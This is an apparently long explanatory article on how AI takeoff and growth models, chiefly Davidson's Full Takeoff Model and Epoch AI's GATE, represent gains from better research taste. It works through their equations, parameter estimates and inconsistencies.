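# How takeoff and growth models represent AI's gains in progress per experiment

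## Research taste and the equation that growth models share

An AI takeoff model is a set of equations for projecting how fast artificial intelligence would improve once AI systems do a growing share of AI research. Forecasters build such models mainly to estimate timing. According to *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, for example, Tom Davidson's model estimates the number of years between AI that could automate 20% of cognitive work and AI that could automate all of it. Other modellers study the possibility of a software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates through better software alone, on a fixed stock of chips. Such an explosion matters, according to Ho and Whitfill's *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, written for the research institute Epoch AI, because it might fit several years of progress into one and let a few companies or states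 gain a great deal of power before most people noticed.

Every takeoff or growth model needs a rule that turns research into progress. AI research consists largely of experiments, so the rule has to account, explicitly or implicitly, for the gain when smarter AI chooses better experiments and learns more from each one. Most modellers start from the same equation but disagree about where this gain belongs.

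Software efficiency is how much capability a training method gets from a given amount of physical computing power, or compute. If a new method produces an equally capable model with half the compute, software efficiency has doubled. Effective compute is physical training compute multiplied by software efficiency, so it rises when a company buys more chips or finds a better method.

Experiment compute is the computing power a project uses for research experiments, as opposed to final training runs or serving users. It is probably a large expense. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, of which 9.6% went to the final training runs of released models. The share was 22.6% at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai, two much smaller Chinese companies. The rest paid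 for experiments, but also for synthetic data and unreleased models, so it is an upper bound on spending on experiment compute.

### Why cheap thinking still has to wait for experiments

If a company could run a million AI researchers, each better than any human, the speedup in AI progress would depend on how much of research is thinking.

Sceptics argue that machine learning is an empirical subject. Nobody can work out from first principles which change to a training method will help, so somebody has to train models to find out, and that takes compute. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, sets out this argument but concludes that compute may well not become a bottleneck until late in an explosion. On the sceptical argument, a huge AI workforce could at first make better use of the available chips. Once it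 had eliminated the waste in its experiments, extra researchers would add nothing, and progress on a fixed stock of chips would then slow down because the easy ideas go first.

The premise is harder to dispute than the conclusion. The essay *You can't skip exploration* describes a hypothetical reasoner that is the best in the world, inhumanly fast, and has as much general knowledge as everyone else combined. It still lacks the facts that nobody has observed. Good reasoning helps it choose the experiment that will supply them, perhaps sooner, but it still has to run that experiment. A perfect simulation would be a partial exception. Forethought mentions an extreme version, in which unlimited AI workers simulate the experiment without any chips by doing a neural network's arithmetic in their heads. It concedes that this is infeasible in practice.

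Waiting time is a separate limit on progress, because an experiment has to finish before anyone can read its result, and some discoveries build on earlier ones. Ho and Whitfill point out that no number of brilliant researchers could produce unlimited progress in five minutes.

### What research taste is

Research taste is skill at setting research directions, choosing experiments and interpreting their results. *TastyBench*, an early attempt to measure it in language models, places it in a project's open-ended decisions, where there is no obvious way to find the right answer, and divides it into strategic and tactical taste. Strategic taste covers choosing which problem to work on and deciding when an odd result deserves a closer look. Tactical taste covers designing an experiment that can distinguish between two hypotheses and interpreting an ambiguous outcome.

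These skills need not go together. A researcher may be good at choosing problems and still run muddled experiments on them, and *TastyBench* lists the relation between the two skills as an open question. It tested only the strategic skill, by asking models to predict which of 38 papers on reinforcement learning would gather citations fastest. The models did badly. The test had no human baseline, and it could not show whether a model recognises a bad idea, because every paper in it described work that had succeeded well enough to publish.

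Better research taste increases how much a team learns per experiment, while faster coding and more chips can increase how many experiments it runs. For example, a team might run 100 experiments a month and learn something useful from ten of them. If it wrote code faster and had idle chips, or if chips were the limit and it bought more, it might run 200 a month and still learn from one in ten. That would be a rise in experiment throughput, the rate at which a project runs experiments given its labour and its experiment compute. With better taste instead, the original team would still run 100 experiments a month but learn something useful from 30.

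That last gain is in progress per experiment, also called experimental efficiency. This is how much technical advance a project gets from one experiment of a given cost. The taste multiplier is the factor by which better taste raises it, with the median human researcher set at 1. If each of the 30 lessons is worth as much as each of the original ten, and the original team had median taste, the multiplier is 3.

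*You can't skip exploration* makes nearly the same distinction between throughput and progress per experiment, but divides gains in the latter into two kinds. The first is "exploration quality", which means choosing more informative experiments, and the second is "modelling efficiency", which means drawing more general lessons from a given observation. An AI could be strong in one and weak in the other, and a single taste multiplier can't represent that difference.

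The boundary between research taste and throughput is blurry in places. Stopping a hopeless run early takes judgement, but it frees compute for another run. Gains in software efficiency also increase the number of experiments a lab can run. Forethought notes that when algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at the same level of capability. This happens even if the lab's judgement has not improved, so the gain belongs under throughput, and crediting it to taste as well would count it twice.

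According to *You can't skip exploration*, people acquire research taste mostly by doing research in a particular field, and that taste loses value as the field changes, which happens quickly in a field like AI. An AI system can pick up some taste from papers and lab notes, and its copies can pool their experience. But if developing new taste requires running new experiments, a shortage of experiment compute also slows the growth of taste, an effect the basic equation has no term for.

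### The law of motion

The equation that most of these models share describes how software efficiency, S, changes over time:

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × research effort

The left side is the speed at which S rises. The exponent β (beta) is the research difficulty exponent. What it does is easier to see after dividing both sides by S, which gives the percentage growth rate of software efficiency:

growth rate of S = research effort ÷ S^β

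If β is zero, a constant research effort produces constant percentage growth indefinitely. If β is positive, the same effort produces smaller percentage gains as S rises, because the easier improvements are already in use. After S has risen tenfold, a project needs ten times its old research effort to keep growing at the old rate if β is 1, and about twice its old effort if β is 0.3. The research note *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), from METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, uses a range for β from 0.3 to 1. β was one of the two parameters that most affected the note's forecast.

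Economists call this a semi-endogenous growth model. Growth comes from research inside the model, but with β above zero it continues at a steady rate only if research effort keeps growing. The form comes from Charles Jones's 1995 model of whole economies. A 2024 study by Erdil and colleagues is also based on Jones's model. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a Google DeepMind paper, describes it as the most detailed study yet of returns to software research.

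Many authors report a different number, r, the "returns to research". To get from β to r, write research effort as F^λ, where F is the combined input of labour and compute, and λ (lambda), usually 1 or less, allows for people duplicating each other's work when many of them work at once. Then

r = λ/β

The parameter r is the number of times S doubles in the long run for each doubling of research input. If r is 2, doubling the input quadruples software efficiency. When λ is 1, r equals 1/β, so r is about 3.3 if β is 0.3, and 1 if β is 1.

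When AI does the research, r = 1 is the threshold between growth that speeds up and growth that slows down. If better software lets the same chips run proportionally more AI researchers, and they are the only research input, F rises in proportion to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^λ ÷ S^β. If r is above 1, λ is larger than β, so the growth rate rises as S rises. If r is below 1, the growing difficulty of research outweighs the added research input, and the growth rate falls.

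Estimates of r fall on both sides of 1. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* uses a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2, after adjusting for compute bottlenecks and for AI becoming smarter. Ho and Whitfill's ranges, based on the historical record, also include values above and below 1. When they allow for experiment compute staying fixed while AI labour grows, they cut r by a factor of about three, and every central estimate drops below 1.

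None of these figures isolates taste. To estimate r, researchers compare the growth of software efficiency with the growth of inputs such as staff, spending on chips or published papers. Staff numbers and chip spending don't measure taste, and paper counts reflect it only to the extent that better researchers publish more. If researchers' taste improved during the years in the data, the measured r already includes some of that improvement, so a modeller who adds a separate taste multiplier may count part of it twice.

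Ho and Whitfill have a broader worry about the equation. Jones wrote it for economies in which research inputs grow by a few percent a year, but takeoff modellers apply it to inputs that grow by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation also has no hard limit on parallel work, so an enormous, instant increase in researchers produces an enormous, almost instant increase in S.

### Labour and experiment compute

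The combined input F still needs a formula. A common choice is the CES function, which combines two inputs with a constant elasticity of substitution, a number for how easily one replaces the other:

F(L, K) = [α K^ρ + (1−α) L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here L is labour, human or artificial, K is experiment compute, and α sets the weight on compute. The parameter ρ (rho) determines how easily labour and compute substitute for each other. Some authors instead report the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1−ρ).

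In the formula, ρ determines whether the inputs are complements or substitutes. When ρ is below zero, they are complements, like bakers and ovens. With only one oven, a second baker helps a little and a tenth hardly helps, because the loaves still have to bake. Similarly, however large L becomes, F stays under a ceiling set by K. In a Forethought example with equal weights and equal starting inputs, ρ = −0.2 means that unlimited labour on fixed compute speeds progress up by at most about 32 times. When ρ is above zero, the inputs are substitutes, like a baker who kneads by hand and a kneading machine, and labour alone can raise F without limit. The borderline case, ρ = 0, is the Cobb-Douglas function, K^α × L^(1−α). It has no ceiling, but doubling labour alone less than doubles F.

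Researchers have not settled which of these describes AI research. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, studied how four leading AI companies changed their mix of staff and compute between 2014 and 2024 as the relative price of the two shifted. They estimated σ at 2.58 when they used raw compute as the input, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. When they instead used the number of near-frontier-scale experiments, the estimate was statistically indistinguishable from zero, which makes the two inputs near-perfect complements. They had 27 observations and had to guess that research compute was always one third of training compute. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) calls the findings inconclusive and suggests that labs give teams randomised amounts of labour and compute, or at least ask managers how much doubling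 each would help.

### Where a gain in progress per experiment can enter

Here T is the taste multiplier, and λ is set to 1 for simplicity. A modeller who believes that smarter AI gets more from each experiment can then represent that belief in any of five places.

| Where the gain enters | What the modeller writes |
|---|---|
| As more labour | F(T×L, K) in place of F(L, K) |
| As more experiment compute | F(L, T×K) in place of F(L, K) |
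| As a factor on the whole output | T × F(L, K) in place of F(L, K) |
| As a different elasticity | the same F(L, K) with a higher ρ |
| As a change in β | the same law of motion with a lower β |

Counting taste as labour is the simplest approach, since one excellent researcher becomes several average ones. It is also easy to do without noticing. Ho and Whitfill observe that most models of an intelligence explosion make AI more numerous, although people have in mind AI getting smarter, and that endless copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably change very little. They know of almost no data on whether a researcher who is twice as smart gets as much done as two. If labour and compute are complements, counting taste as labour also puts the same ceiling on the gains from better taste as on the gains from more researchers.

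The case for treating taste as compute is that a well-chosen experiment saves the compute that several bad ones would have used. *TastyBench* calls taste a "compute efficiency multiplier" for this reason. Part of taste fits naturally into the near-frontier version of Whitfill and Wu's model, which multiplies the number of full-scale experiments a lab has the compute to run by a factor x for the lab's ability to extrapolate from small ones. A lab that can trust results from runs a thousandth of the size has an x of 1,000. Whitfill and Wu note that a constant x does not affect whether an explosion happens, and give as an example the case in which AI extrapolates no better than people do. If AI kept getting better at extrapolating, x would rise and the supply of experiments would grow without new chips.

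The AI Futures Model, a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, multiplies the whole output by a factor for research taste, so better taste makes each hour of coding labor and each hour of chip time produce more.

Better research taste could also raise the elasticity of substitution between labour and compute. Whitfill and Wu suggest that extra labour can substitute for running more experiments by designing and selecting them carefully. Forethought gives better experiment design as one reason for putting ρ between −0.2 and 0 in AI research, whereas economists' estimates for other activities run from about −1.2 to −0.15. Those estimates come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varied by perhaps a factor of two, and they cover the effect of adding workers but not of making them smarter. Unlike a multiplier, a higher ρ has no immediate effect. If both inputs start at 1,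 the formula gives F = 1 for any ρ, so raising ρ makes no difference until labour exceeds compute.

A lower β means that smarter researchers find the next improvement easier to reach than the historical trend implies. Ho and Whitfill allow that the returns to intelligence in research could be extremely high, which would in effect raise r. They also note that r would be lower if the output of research is intelligence and intelligence has grown more slowly than effective compute. Lowering β overlaps with multiplying the whole output by T. If T grows in proportion to S^m, where m measures how fast taste improves as software does, the exponent on S becomes 1−β+m, as if β had fallen by m.

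METR leaves the gain out in its 2026 note. The note's model uses the shared law of motion with a Cobb-Douglas mix of labour and compute, and has eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Model. METR treats early research taste as continuous with the planning that goes into coding, and ignores later taste. It therefore forecasts when AI research becomes automated, but not how fast AI improves afterwards. METR warns that takeoff could be faster than its equations imply if superhuman taste makes AI development orders of magnitude more efficient.

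## The Full Takeoff Model: taste gains counted as automated labour

Many later takeoff models are based on Tom Davidson's 2023 Full Takeoff Model or on objections to it. Davidson (2023) summarised the model for Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, and derived most of the parameters in a longer document, *Takeoff speeds report*. Epoch AI wrote the code, and its *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* introduced a website where anyone can change the inputs and rerun the simulation.

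Davidson built on Bio Anchors, Ajeya Cotra's framework for estimating how much compute it would take to train human-level AI with 2020 algorithms. He defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can perform roughly 100% of cognitive tasks as well as a human professional, with each task weighted by its economic value in 2020. He added a second, lower training requirement for AI that can perform only 20% of those tasks. He calls the difference between the two requirements the effective FLOP gap, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation on a chip.

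His best guess is that the gap is four orders of magnitude. With 2020 algorithms, 10^32 FLOP would be enough for AI that can perform 20% of tasks, and 10^36 would be enough for AGI. He acknowledges that the evidence is thin. He compared GPT-2 with GPT-3, extrapolated benchmark scores and looked at how intelligence varies with brain size in people and chimpanzees. These comparisons suggest different gaps, and he considers anything from one to eight orders of magnitude plausible.

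### The loop

Each time step in the model starts with investment. Davidson assumes that companies and governments "wake up" to the value of AI when it can automate 6% of cognitive tasks. After that, human labour in software research grows by 25% a year instead of 20%, and the labour and equipment in hardware research grow by 17% instead of about 4%. The largest training run's share of the world's chips also roughly triples each year until it reaches a cap.

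Spending then determines training compute:

effective compute in the largest run = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

The size of that run determines which tasks AI can perform. Automating a task also requires enough chips to run enough AIs to replace the people now doing it, but Davidson found that this requirement rarely limited automation.

AI then takes over some of the tasks in software and hardware research. This raises research input, which improves algorithms and chips and so increases effective compute. In the next time step, a larger training run automates more tasks, and the same stock of chips runs more AIs on the tasks that AI already does.

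### The research input for software

Davidson gives a simplified formula for the yearly input to software research:

I = L^(1−f) × C^f

L is the number of human researchers, C is the effective compute that runs AI researchers, and f is the fraction of cognitive tasks that AI performs. The growth rate of I is (1−f) times the growth rate of L plus f times the growth rate of C. If effective compute grows by 100% a year and AI does a quarter of the tasks, AI adds 25 percentage points to the annual growth rate of I, which matches Davidson's guess for how fast the human input would grow by itself.

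This formula leaves out bottlenecks from unautomated tasks, so the simulation uses a CES function over tasks instead. Davidson's best guess for its parameter ρ is −0.5, an elasticity of substitution of about 0.67. Suppose AI automates half of all research tasks. The researchers move to the other half and can put twice as much work into each task, so research input doubles. Even if AI then does far more work on the automated half, research input rises by at most another factor of four at this value of ρ. In general, automating a fraction x of tasks multiplies research input by between 1/(1−x) and 1/(1−x)^3. For three quarters of tasks, that is between 4 and 64 times.

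Human tasks stop being a bottleneck once AI does all of them, but a fixed share of research tasks remains that neither people nor AI can do. In hardware research, machines and equipment do these tasks, for instance when a team tests a new material. Davidson gives physical compute the same role in software research, because experiments need it to run.

After full automation, software research input therefore takes this form, in the notation of the previous section:

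I = F(q × N, E)

N is the number of AIs that the available compute can run, counted in human equivalents. The factor q is a one-off productivity advantage of AI researchers over people, and E is the physical compute for experiments. F is a CES function in which the two inputs are complements.

For hardware research, where there is a limit comparable to the one from E, Davidson guesses that unlimited AGIs with no additional equipment would speed up progress about 100 times. He calls this a "wild guess" based on a few weakly relevant sources. His simplified hardware formula gives equipment a weight of 30%, and with that weight a 100-fold ceiling implies a ρ of about −0.26. That is slightly more pessimistic than the range of −0.2 to 0 given for AI research in a 2025 Forethought paper where Davidson returned to compute bottlenecks.

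The published simulation may not include the experiment limit for software. Davidson writes in the summary, and again in the main text of *Takeoff speeds report*, that it does. But in a footnote there on how fast software would improve after AGI, he writes that "the simulation omits bottlenecks from computational experiments". The footnote may describe an earlier version of the code. If it is accurate, the simulated progress around AGI is too fast by the model's own logic.

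### From research input to better algorithms

Davidson uses the same law of motion as most other modellers to turn research input into progress, but he states it in terms of cumulative input. Each time cumulative software research input doubles, software efficiency doubles r times. His central value for r is 1.25, which corresponds to a research difficulty exponent β of 0.8 if there is no penalty for parallel work.

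The number comes from a short calculation on poor data. OpenAI had found that the compute needed to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, halved every 16 months up to 2020, which is an efficiency growth rate of 52% a year. Tamay Besiroglu's dissertation implied that research input in computer vision grew by about 20% a year in the same period. Dividing the first rate by the second gives roughly 2.5. Davidson then halved this, reasoning that researchers get quick feedback on image classification and would improve more slowly at something nobody has done before, such as training AGI.

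Besiroglu had counted paper authors and weighted each by the average scientist's salary in their country, as a rough adjustment for quality. Davidson found this adjustment unconvincing because the new authors in each country were probably young. If they were also less skilled than the people already in the field, true research input grew more slowly than 20%, and the returns to it were higher than he calculated. Unmeasured changes in researchers' taste therefore affect the estimate of r.

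Davidson's r leaves out λ, the parallelisation penalty, so what the previous section called r is his r multiplied by λ. Historical data determine only this product, so a modeller who assumes a harsher penalty must also assume a higher r, and the condition for a software intelligence explosion does not change.

### Where better taste would have to go

None of these parameters lets a smarter AI get more from one experiment. A larger training run increases the number of tasks that AI can perform, but each task is either automated or not. An AI that barely matches a person at designing experiments therefore contributes as much per copy as one that is far better. The model also has no factor on E. Since E is physical compute, it doesn't grow when better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs.

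The closest thing to a taste multiplier is q, which Davidson sets at about 60 for research. He attributes this advantage to faster thinking, no sleep or leisure, better motivation and coordination, and the possibility of making every AGI a copy of the most productive one. Copying the most productive AGI would include copying its taste, since it would presumably be good at choosing experiments. But q multiplies the number of workers. This makes no difference if 60 average researchers are interchangeable with one researcher who has 60 times the output, but it matters a lot if that one researcher gets her results from fewer experiments, because she then needs less of E.

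With Davidson's hardware figures, a weight of 30% on the physical input and ρ at −0.26, multiplying cognitive labour by 60 from a balanced start multiplies research input by about 10.5. By the time AI does all the tasks, cognitive labour is already plentiful, so a further 60-fold increase would multiply research input by less than 10.5. A taste multiplier of 60 on the whole output would multiply that output by 60 in either case.

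A modeller could instead include the gain in the elasticity by setting ρ closer to zero, but the Full Takeoff Model keeps ρ constant. Because ρ has the same value for human researchers in 2022 as for AI at the end of the simulation, it can't represent research judgement that improves as AI does.

The returns parameter, r, can accommodate a larger taste effect, because Davidson ran the simulation with values from 0.8 to 5. If taste improved by a factor of 2.5 for every tenfold gain in software efficiency, β in the law of motion would fall from 0.8 to 0.4, which is the same as raising r from 1.25 to 2.5. Davidson reports that using 2.5 would bring AGI forward by about three years and make takeoff faster. That probably overstates what better AI taste would do before AGI, because a higher r speeds up all research from the first year of the simulation, while AI's taste could matter only once AI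 is choosing the experiments.

One mechanism in the model converts a large quantity of AI labour into something like quality. An AI can often do better on a problem by thinking longer, for example by generating many answers and submitting the best one. Davidson therefore lets extra running time make up for a smaller training run. In one of his examples, developers do a training run 100 times too small for AGI, but have enough chips to run 100 billion AGIs. They might give up a factor of 100 in numbers to compensate for the smaller run, and so get the output of one billion AGIs. Including this trade-off moves his best-guess date for full automation about five years earlier. The trade-off affects whether AI can do a task at all, but not how much AI learns from an experiment.

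### What happens once AI does every task

When f reaches 1, more training can't automate anything further, so AI research improves only because there are more AIs. Davidson illustrates the feedback with 1,000 AGIs working on software. Suppose they take a year to double the cumulative research input. With his central value for r, 1.25, software efficiency rises by a factor of about 2.4, so the same chips can run nearly 2,400 AGIs. The next doubling of cumulative input needs twice as much work, but the larger workforce finishes it in about ten months, and each later doubling is faster. With r at 0.8, the second doubling would take nearly 14 months and progress would slow.

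The 1,400 new AGIs in this example, which has no term for experiments, have the same research taste as the first 1,000. If E stays fixed, research input eventually levels off under the CES ceiling. Better taste would raise that ceiling without buying chips, but the model's structure doesn't allow this.

Davidson nevertheless expects the period after AGI to be short. In a rough calculation, he starts with 20,000 good researchers who double software efficiency every two years, which is 40,000 researcher-years per doubling. He assumes a doubling will be 100 times harder by the time AGI arrives, so it will take four million researcher-years. If developers can then run 100 million AGIs, each as productive as one person, the doubling would take about two weeks. He puts the first doubling at about a month. On more aggressive assumptions he gets a couple of weeks, and he remarks that experiments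 would begin to be a bottleneck in that case.

From this he concludes that AI would probably go from AGI to superintelligence, meaning AI that far surpasses people at nearly all cognitive tasks, in less than a year. He expects this even though expensive experiments, or the need to repeat training runs that last several months, could slow progress. The model doesn't represent thinking that is better than human, so his forecast is based on the number and speed of the AIs and his own judgement about what their combined output would achieve.

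### The three-year result

The model's best-known number is a takeoff of three years. *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, gives this as the time between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. The model takes longer, five years, to cross a gap of four orders of magnitude.

| Version of the calculation | Effective FLOP gap | Years from 20% to 100% |
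|---|---|---|
| Simple arithmetic, human investment only | 4 orders of magnitude | 8 |
| Full model, human investment only | 4 orders of magnitude | 12 |
| Full model with AI automation, best guesses | 4 orders of magnitude | 5 |
| Median of 10,000 simulations | 3.3 orders of magnitude | 2.9 |

The last row is from a Monte Carlo analysis, which reruns the model many times with parameters drawn at random from ranges Davidson chose. He redrew any combination that implied AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of research and development. Many of those combinations paired a large gap with a low training requirement for AGI, so dropping them reduced the median gap from 4 to 3.3 orders of magnitude. The simulations also allow AI research to be easier to automate than other work, which shortens takeoff further.

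Going from 20% to 100% takes less than 0.8 years in one run in ten, and more than 12.5 years in another one in ten. The median is 4.3 years for tasks in software and hardware research, rather than the whole economy. The online *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* gives a median of 3.6 years for the economy and puts full automation in 2045, two years later than Davidson's summary does.

Davidson tested which inputs matter most by moving each one from its conservative to its aggressive value while holding the others fixed. The training requirement for AGI had the largest effect on takeoff speed, followed by the effective FLOP gap, the parallelisation penalty and the returns to software research. The other three inputs in his top seven were the relative ease of automating AI research, the bottleneck from cognitive tasks that AI can't yet do, and the trade-off between training and thinking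 time. Neither the weight on experiment compute nor its elasticity was in the top seven.

That ranking makes sense for the period Davidson measured, but it would be a mistake to apply it to the period after AGI. His measurement ends when AI can automate all cognitive tasks, and a shortage of experiment compute slows progress most after that, when AI labour is growing fastest. Physical compute also grows quickly in the simulation. One year before full automation, the median doubling times across the simulations, calculated separately, are 0.3 years for FLOP per dollar and 0.2 years for software efficiency. Researchers can therefore run many more experiments even if they learn no more from each. In a software intelligence explosion, with the stock of chips held fixed, they would not get the extra experiments that growth in physical compute provides.

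Davidson adjusted the simulation's output to reach his final view. He added about ten percentage points to the chance of a takeoff shorter than a year, mostly because AI might improve in a sudden jump that the model can't represent. He also lengthened takeoff by about 30% in general, to allow for delays in deploying AI, reassigning staff and gathering data. He made no adjustment for AI with better research judgement than any human.

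### How its assumptions have held up

Nobody can score the three-year forecast until AI has passed both milestones, but some of its inputs are easier to check. Spending on training, for example, has very probably grown faster than Davidson assumed. He started from an estimate that PaLM, Google's largest language model in 2022, cost about $10 million to train, and he guessed that the most expensive training run of 2030 would cost about $4 billion. Steady growth between the two implies about $45 million in 2024. Denain and Wu's estimates imply that OpenAI spent about $480 million that year on the final training runs of its released models. That sum covers several models, but the largest run would have cost as little as $45 million only if OpenAI had split the money equally among 11 runs.

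His assumption that software efficiency doubles every 2.5 years was cautious from the start, since most measurements in particular fields gave one to two years. In discussing superintelligence in the same summary, he wrote that software was already doubling roughly every year. He estimated that a faster rate would bring AGI forward by two to five years and speed up takeoff.

Faster growth in training compute brings the milestones closer, but it can also make takeoff longer. One of the quickest ways to cross the gap is for a single developer to take a much larger share of the world's chips, and companies that have scaled up before AI reaches the 20% mark have less room left to do this. Davidson noted that scaling early was a sure way to avoid the most abrupt version of takeoff, in which one company buys most of a chip-maker's output for a year and trains a model 100 times larger than any before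 it.

Other critics thought Davidson's dates were too early. *Review Report of Davidson on Takeoff Speeds 2023*, published with Davidson's encouragement, gives five independent arguments for later dates. It is too soon to tell who is right, because the main set of simulations gave full automation only a 1% chance of arriving by late 2025 and a 10% chance by the middle of 2029, with a median of 2043.

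Those dates depend heavily on Bio Anchors' estimate of the compute needed for AGI. When Davidson lowered the median requirement from about 10^36 to 10^31 FLOP, the median date moved to 2033 and the median takeoff shortened to 1.7 years. METR's simpler model predicts 99% automation of AI research around 2032. That is closer to Davidson's second date, but the milestone is narrower than the automation of all cognitive work.

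## GATE: research progress as a function of investment

In the Full Takeoff Model, spending on AI grows at rates that Davidson chose in advance. *GATE: An Integrated Assessment Model for AI Automation* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) presents a later model from Epoch AI, called Growth and AI Transition Endogenous. "Endogenous" means that the model's equations determine the level of investment in AI.

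The research input in GATE is money. Its research equations have no terms for experiments or for human or AI researchers, so there is no obvious way to represent research taste in them.

### How the three parts fit together

The first part of the model converts investment into effective compute. Investors can buy chips or fund research into better chips or algorithms. A better algorithm raises the effective compute of every chip already in use, whereas a better chip design improves only later purchases. The cost of buying chips rises steeply with the pace of expansion, and about 30% of the stock wears out each year.

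The second part models how effective compute leads to automation. As in Davidson's model, a larger training run lets AI do a larger share of the economy's tasks. By default, AI can do 10% of tasks at the start of 2025. The share begins to rise when effective training compute reaches about 10^30.5 FLOP, and it reaches 100% at 10^36.5. Compute not used for training powers "digital workers", which do the tasks that AI can do.

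The third part combines people, digital workers and ordinary capital to produce world output. Tasks are complements, with a ρ of −0.65, so the tasks that only people can do limit the output of the whole economy. This ρ is unrelated to the balance between researchers and experiments.

GATE represents all investors as one imaginary decision-maker, whom economists call a social planner. Each year the planner divides world output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, and divides compute between training and running AI. The planner tries to maximize the discounted value of consumption over time. By default, it knows from the start that AI will eventually do every task, so it invests heavily long before the investment pays off. Users can make the planner less certain of this, and can also switch on an "R&D wedge", which represents investors who capture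 only part of the benefits of research.

### The research equations

Software efficiency, S, grows according to an extended version of the shared law of motion:

growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ × Λ(S)

I is annual spending on software research, in dollars. The exponent φ (phi) has the same role as β, and λ sets how strongly extra spending speeds up progress. Epoch AI chooses the scaling constant θ (theta) so that the equation reproduces the growth rate at the start of the simulation.

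The last factor, Λ, slows research down as software approaches a ceiling, S_max:

Λ(S) = (log S_max − log S) ÷ (log S_max − log S_0)

S_0 is the starting value of S. Λ is 1 at the start and zero at the ceiling. With the default ceiling of 10,000, it falls to one half when S has risen 100-fold. Hardware efficiency, which is computing power per dollar, follows an equation of the same form with its own parameters. Epoch AI lists these defaults in the documentation for the playground, the online version of the model:

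| Parameter | Software | Hardware |
|---|---|---|
| Starting efficiency | 1, by definition | 10^18 FLOP per year per dollar |
| Ceiling | 10^4 | 10^23 FLOP per year per dollar |
| Starting research spending | $5 billion a year | $100 billion a year |
| Starting growth in efficiency | 70% a year | 27.5% a year |
| λ | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| Returns to research, λ/φ | 1.25 | 5.2 |

λ is low for two reasons. In a 2024 study, Erdil and colleagues found a value of about 0.4 for human labour on Stockfish, a chess program. Epoch AI multiplies this by 0.35 because part of any extra spending raises prices instead of buying more research. A tenfold increase in spending therefore buys about 2.2 times as much research labour and speeds up software progress by only 38%.

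The $5 billion is a rough estimate of salaries, for 50,000 researchers at $100,000 each. It leaves out experiment compute, yet Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI alone spent about that much on research and development compute in 2024. If the true starting figure is higher, the planner's later spending is a smaller multiple of it, and GATE overestimates the effect of that spending. But because λ is so low, even a tenfold error would change the growth rate by only 38%.

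Epoch AI calls GATE's limit on software progress "highly speculative". By default, the model lets better algorithms save up to four orders of magnitude of compute, which assumes that the gains since about 2014 will happen once more. An argument from image classification suggests that algorithms could eventually save ten orders of magnitude, and a comparison with the human brain suggests twelve.

The documentation and the *GATE* paper also give different values of φ for software, which affects the results a good deal. In the documentation, returns of 1.25 and a λ of 0.14 imply that φ is 0.112. The paper gives 0.32, found by dividing the unadjusted λ of 0.4 by 1.25. Combined with the adjusted λ of 0.14, that makes the returns to a dollar of software research about 0.44. The paper's value makes sense if 1.25 measures the returns to labour, and the documentation's makes sense if it measures the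 returns to money. Ignoring the ceiling, to keep software growing at the same rate after a tenfold gain in efficiency, a planner must spend about six times as much under the documentation's value and about 190 times as much under the paper's.

### Whether AI does any of the research

The AI Futures Project describes GATE as modelling automated R&D much as Davidson's Full Takeoff Model does, which is only partly right. GATE borrows Davidson's compute gap between the first wave of automation and the last, his trade-off between training and running time, and his estimate of the returns to hardware research. But in Davidson's model AI takes over research tasks and so adds directly to the research input, which it does not do in GATE. According to the *GATE* paper, using total investment as the input avoids the need to track human or AI labour in research. A footnote adds that this release doesn't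 allow AI to automate research that raises general productivity. The compute budget also includes no compute for AI researchers, because all effective compute goes into training or into running digital workers who produce ordinary output.

In GATE, more capable AI affects research indirectly, by raising world output and so giving the planner more money to spend on research. On a generous reading, AI does some of the research, since digital workers help produce the output that pays for it. But this feedback is weak even in a favourable case.

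Suppose AI does every task and human labour hardly matters. A doubling of software efficiency then doubles the digital workforce and, with ordinary capital held fixed, raises output by about 57%. If software research keeps its share of output, the extra money speeds up software progress by 6.5%. The growing difficulty of research slows it by 7.5% with the documentation's φ, or by 20% with the paper's. The first doubling also uses up 7.5% of the distance to the ceiling, which slows progress further. The growth rate of software efficiency therefore falls, whereas the same returns of 1.25 make it rise in Davidson's example with 1,000 AGIs.

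A user who wants to represent research automation in GATE could raise λ. The 0.35 adjustment fits a world where researchers are scarce and extra money pushes up their wages. It fits AI researchers less well because a company can run more of them by buying more chips. Dropping the adjustment would return λ to 0.4. The same investment would then buy more research, but researchers would learn no more from each experiment than before.

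### Where better experiments would go

GATE has no term for progress per experiment. Its nearest equivalent is θ, which sets how much progress a given research budget produces. If AI with better taste got three times as much progress from the same budget, θ would triple, and so would the growth rate of software efficiency.

If a threefold gain were entered as a tripling of investment, I, progress would speed up by only 17%. To triple the growth rate through spending alone, the planner would have to raise the software research budget about 2,600-fold, to some $13 trillion a year, or roughly 12% of world output.

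For smarter AI to produce the gain, θ would have to rise with AI's capability, for example with the size of the largest training run, but GATE holds θ constant. The closest playground setting is the starting growth rate of software efficiency, because Epoch AI fits θ to it. Tripling θ means raising this setting from 70% to 210% a year, above the top of Epoch AI's range (a doubling every eight months). The faster progress would also begin in 2025, before AI's taste had improved.

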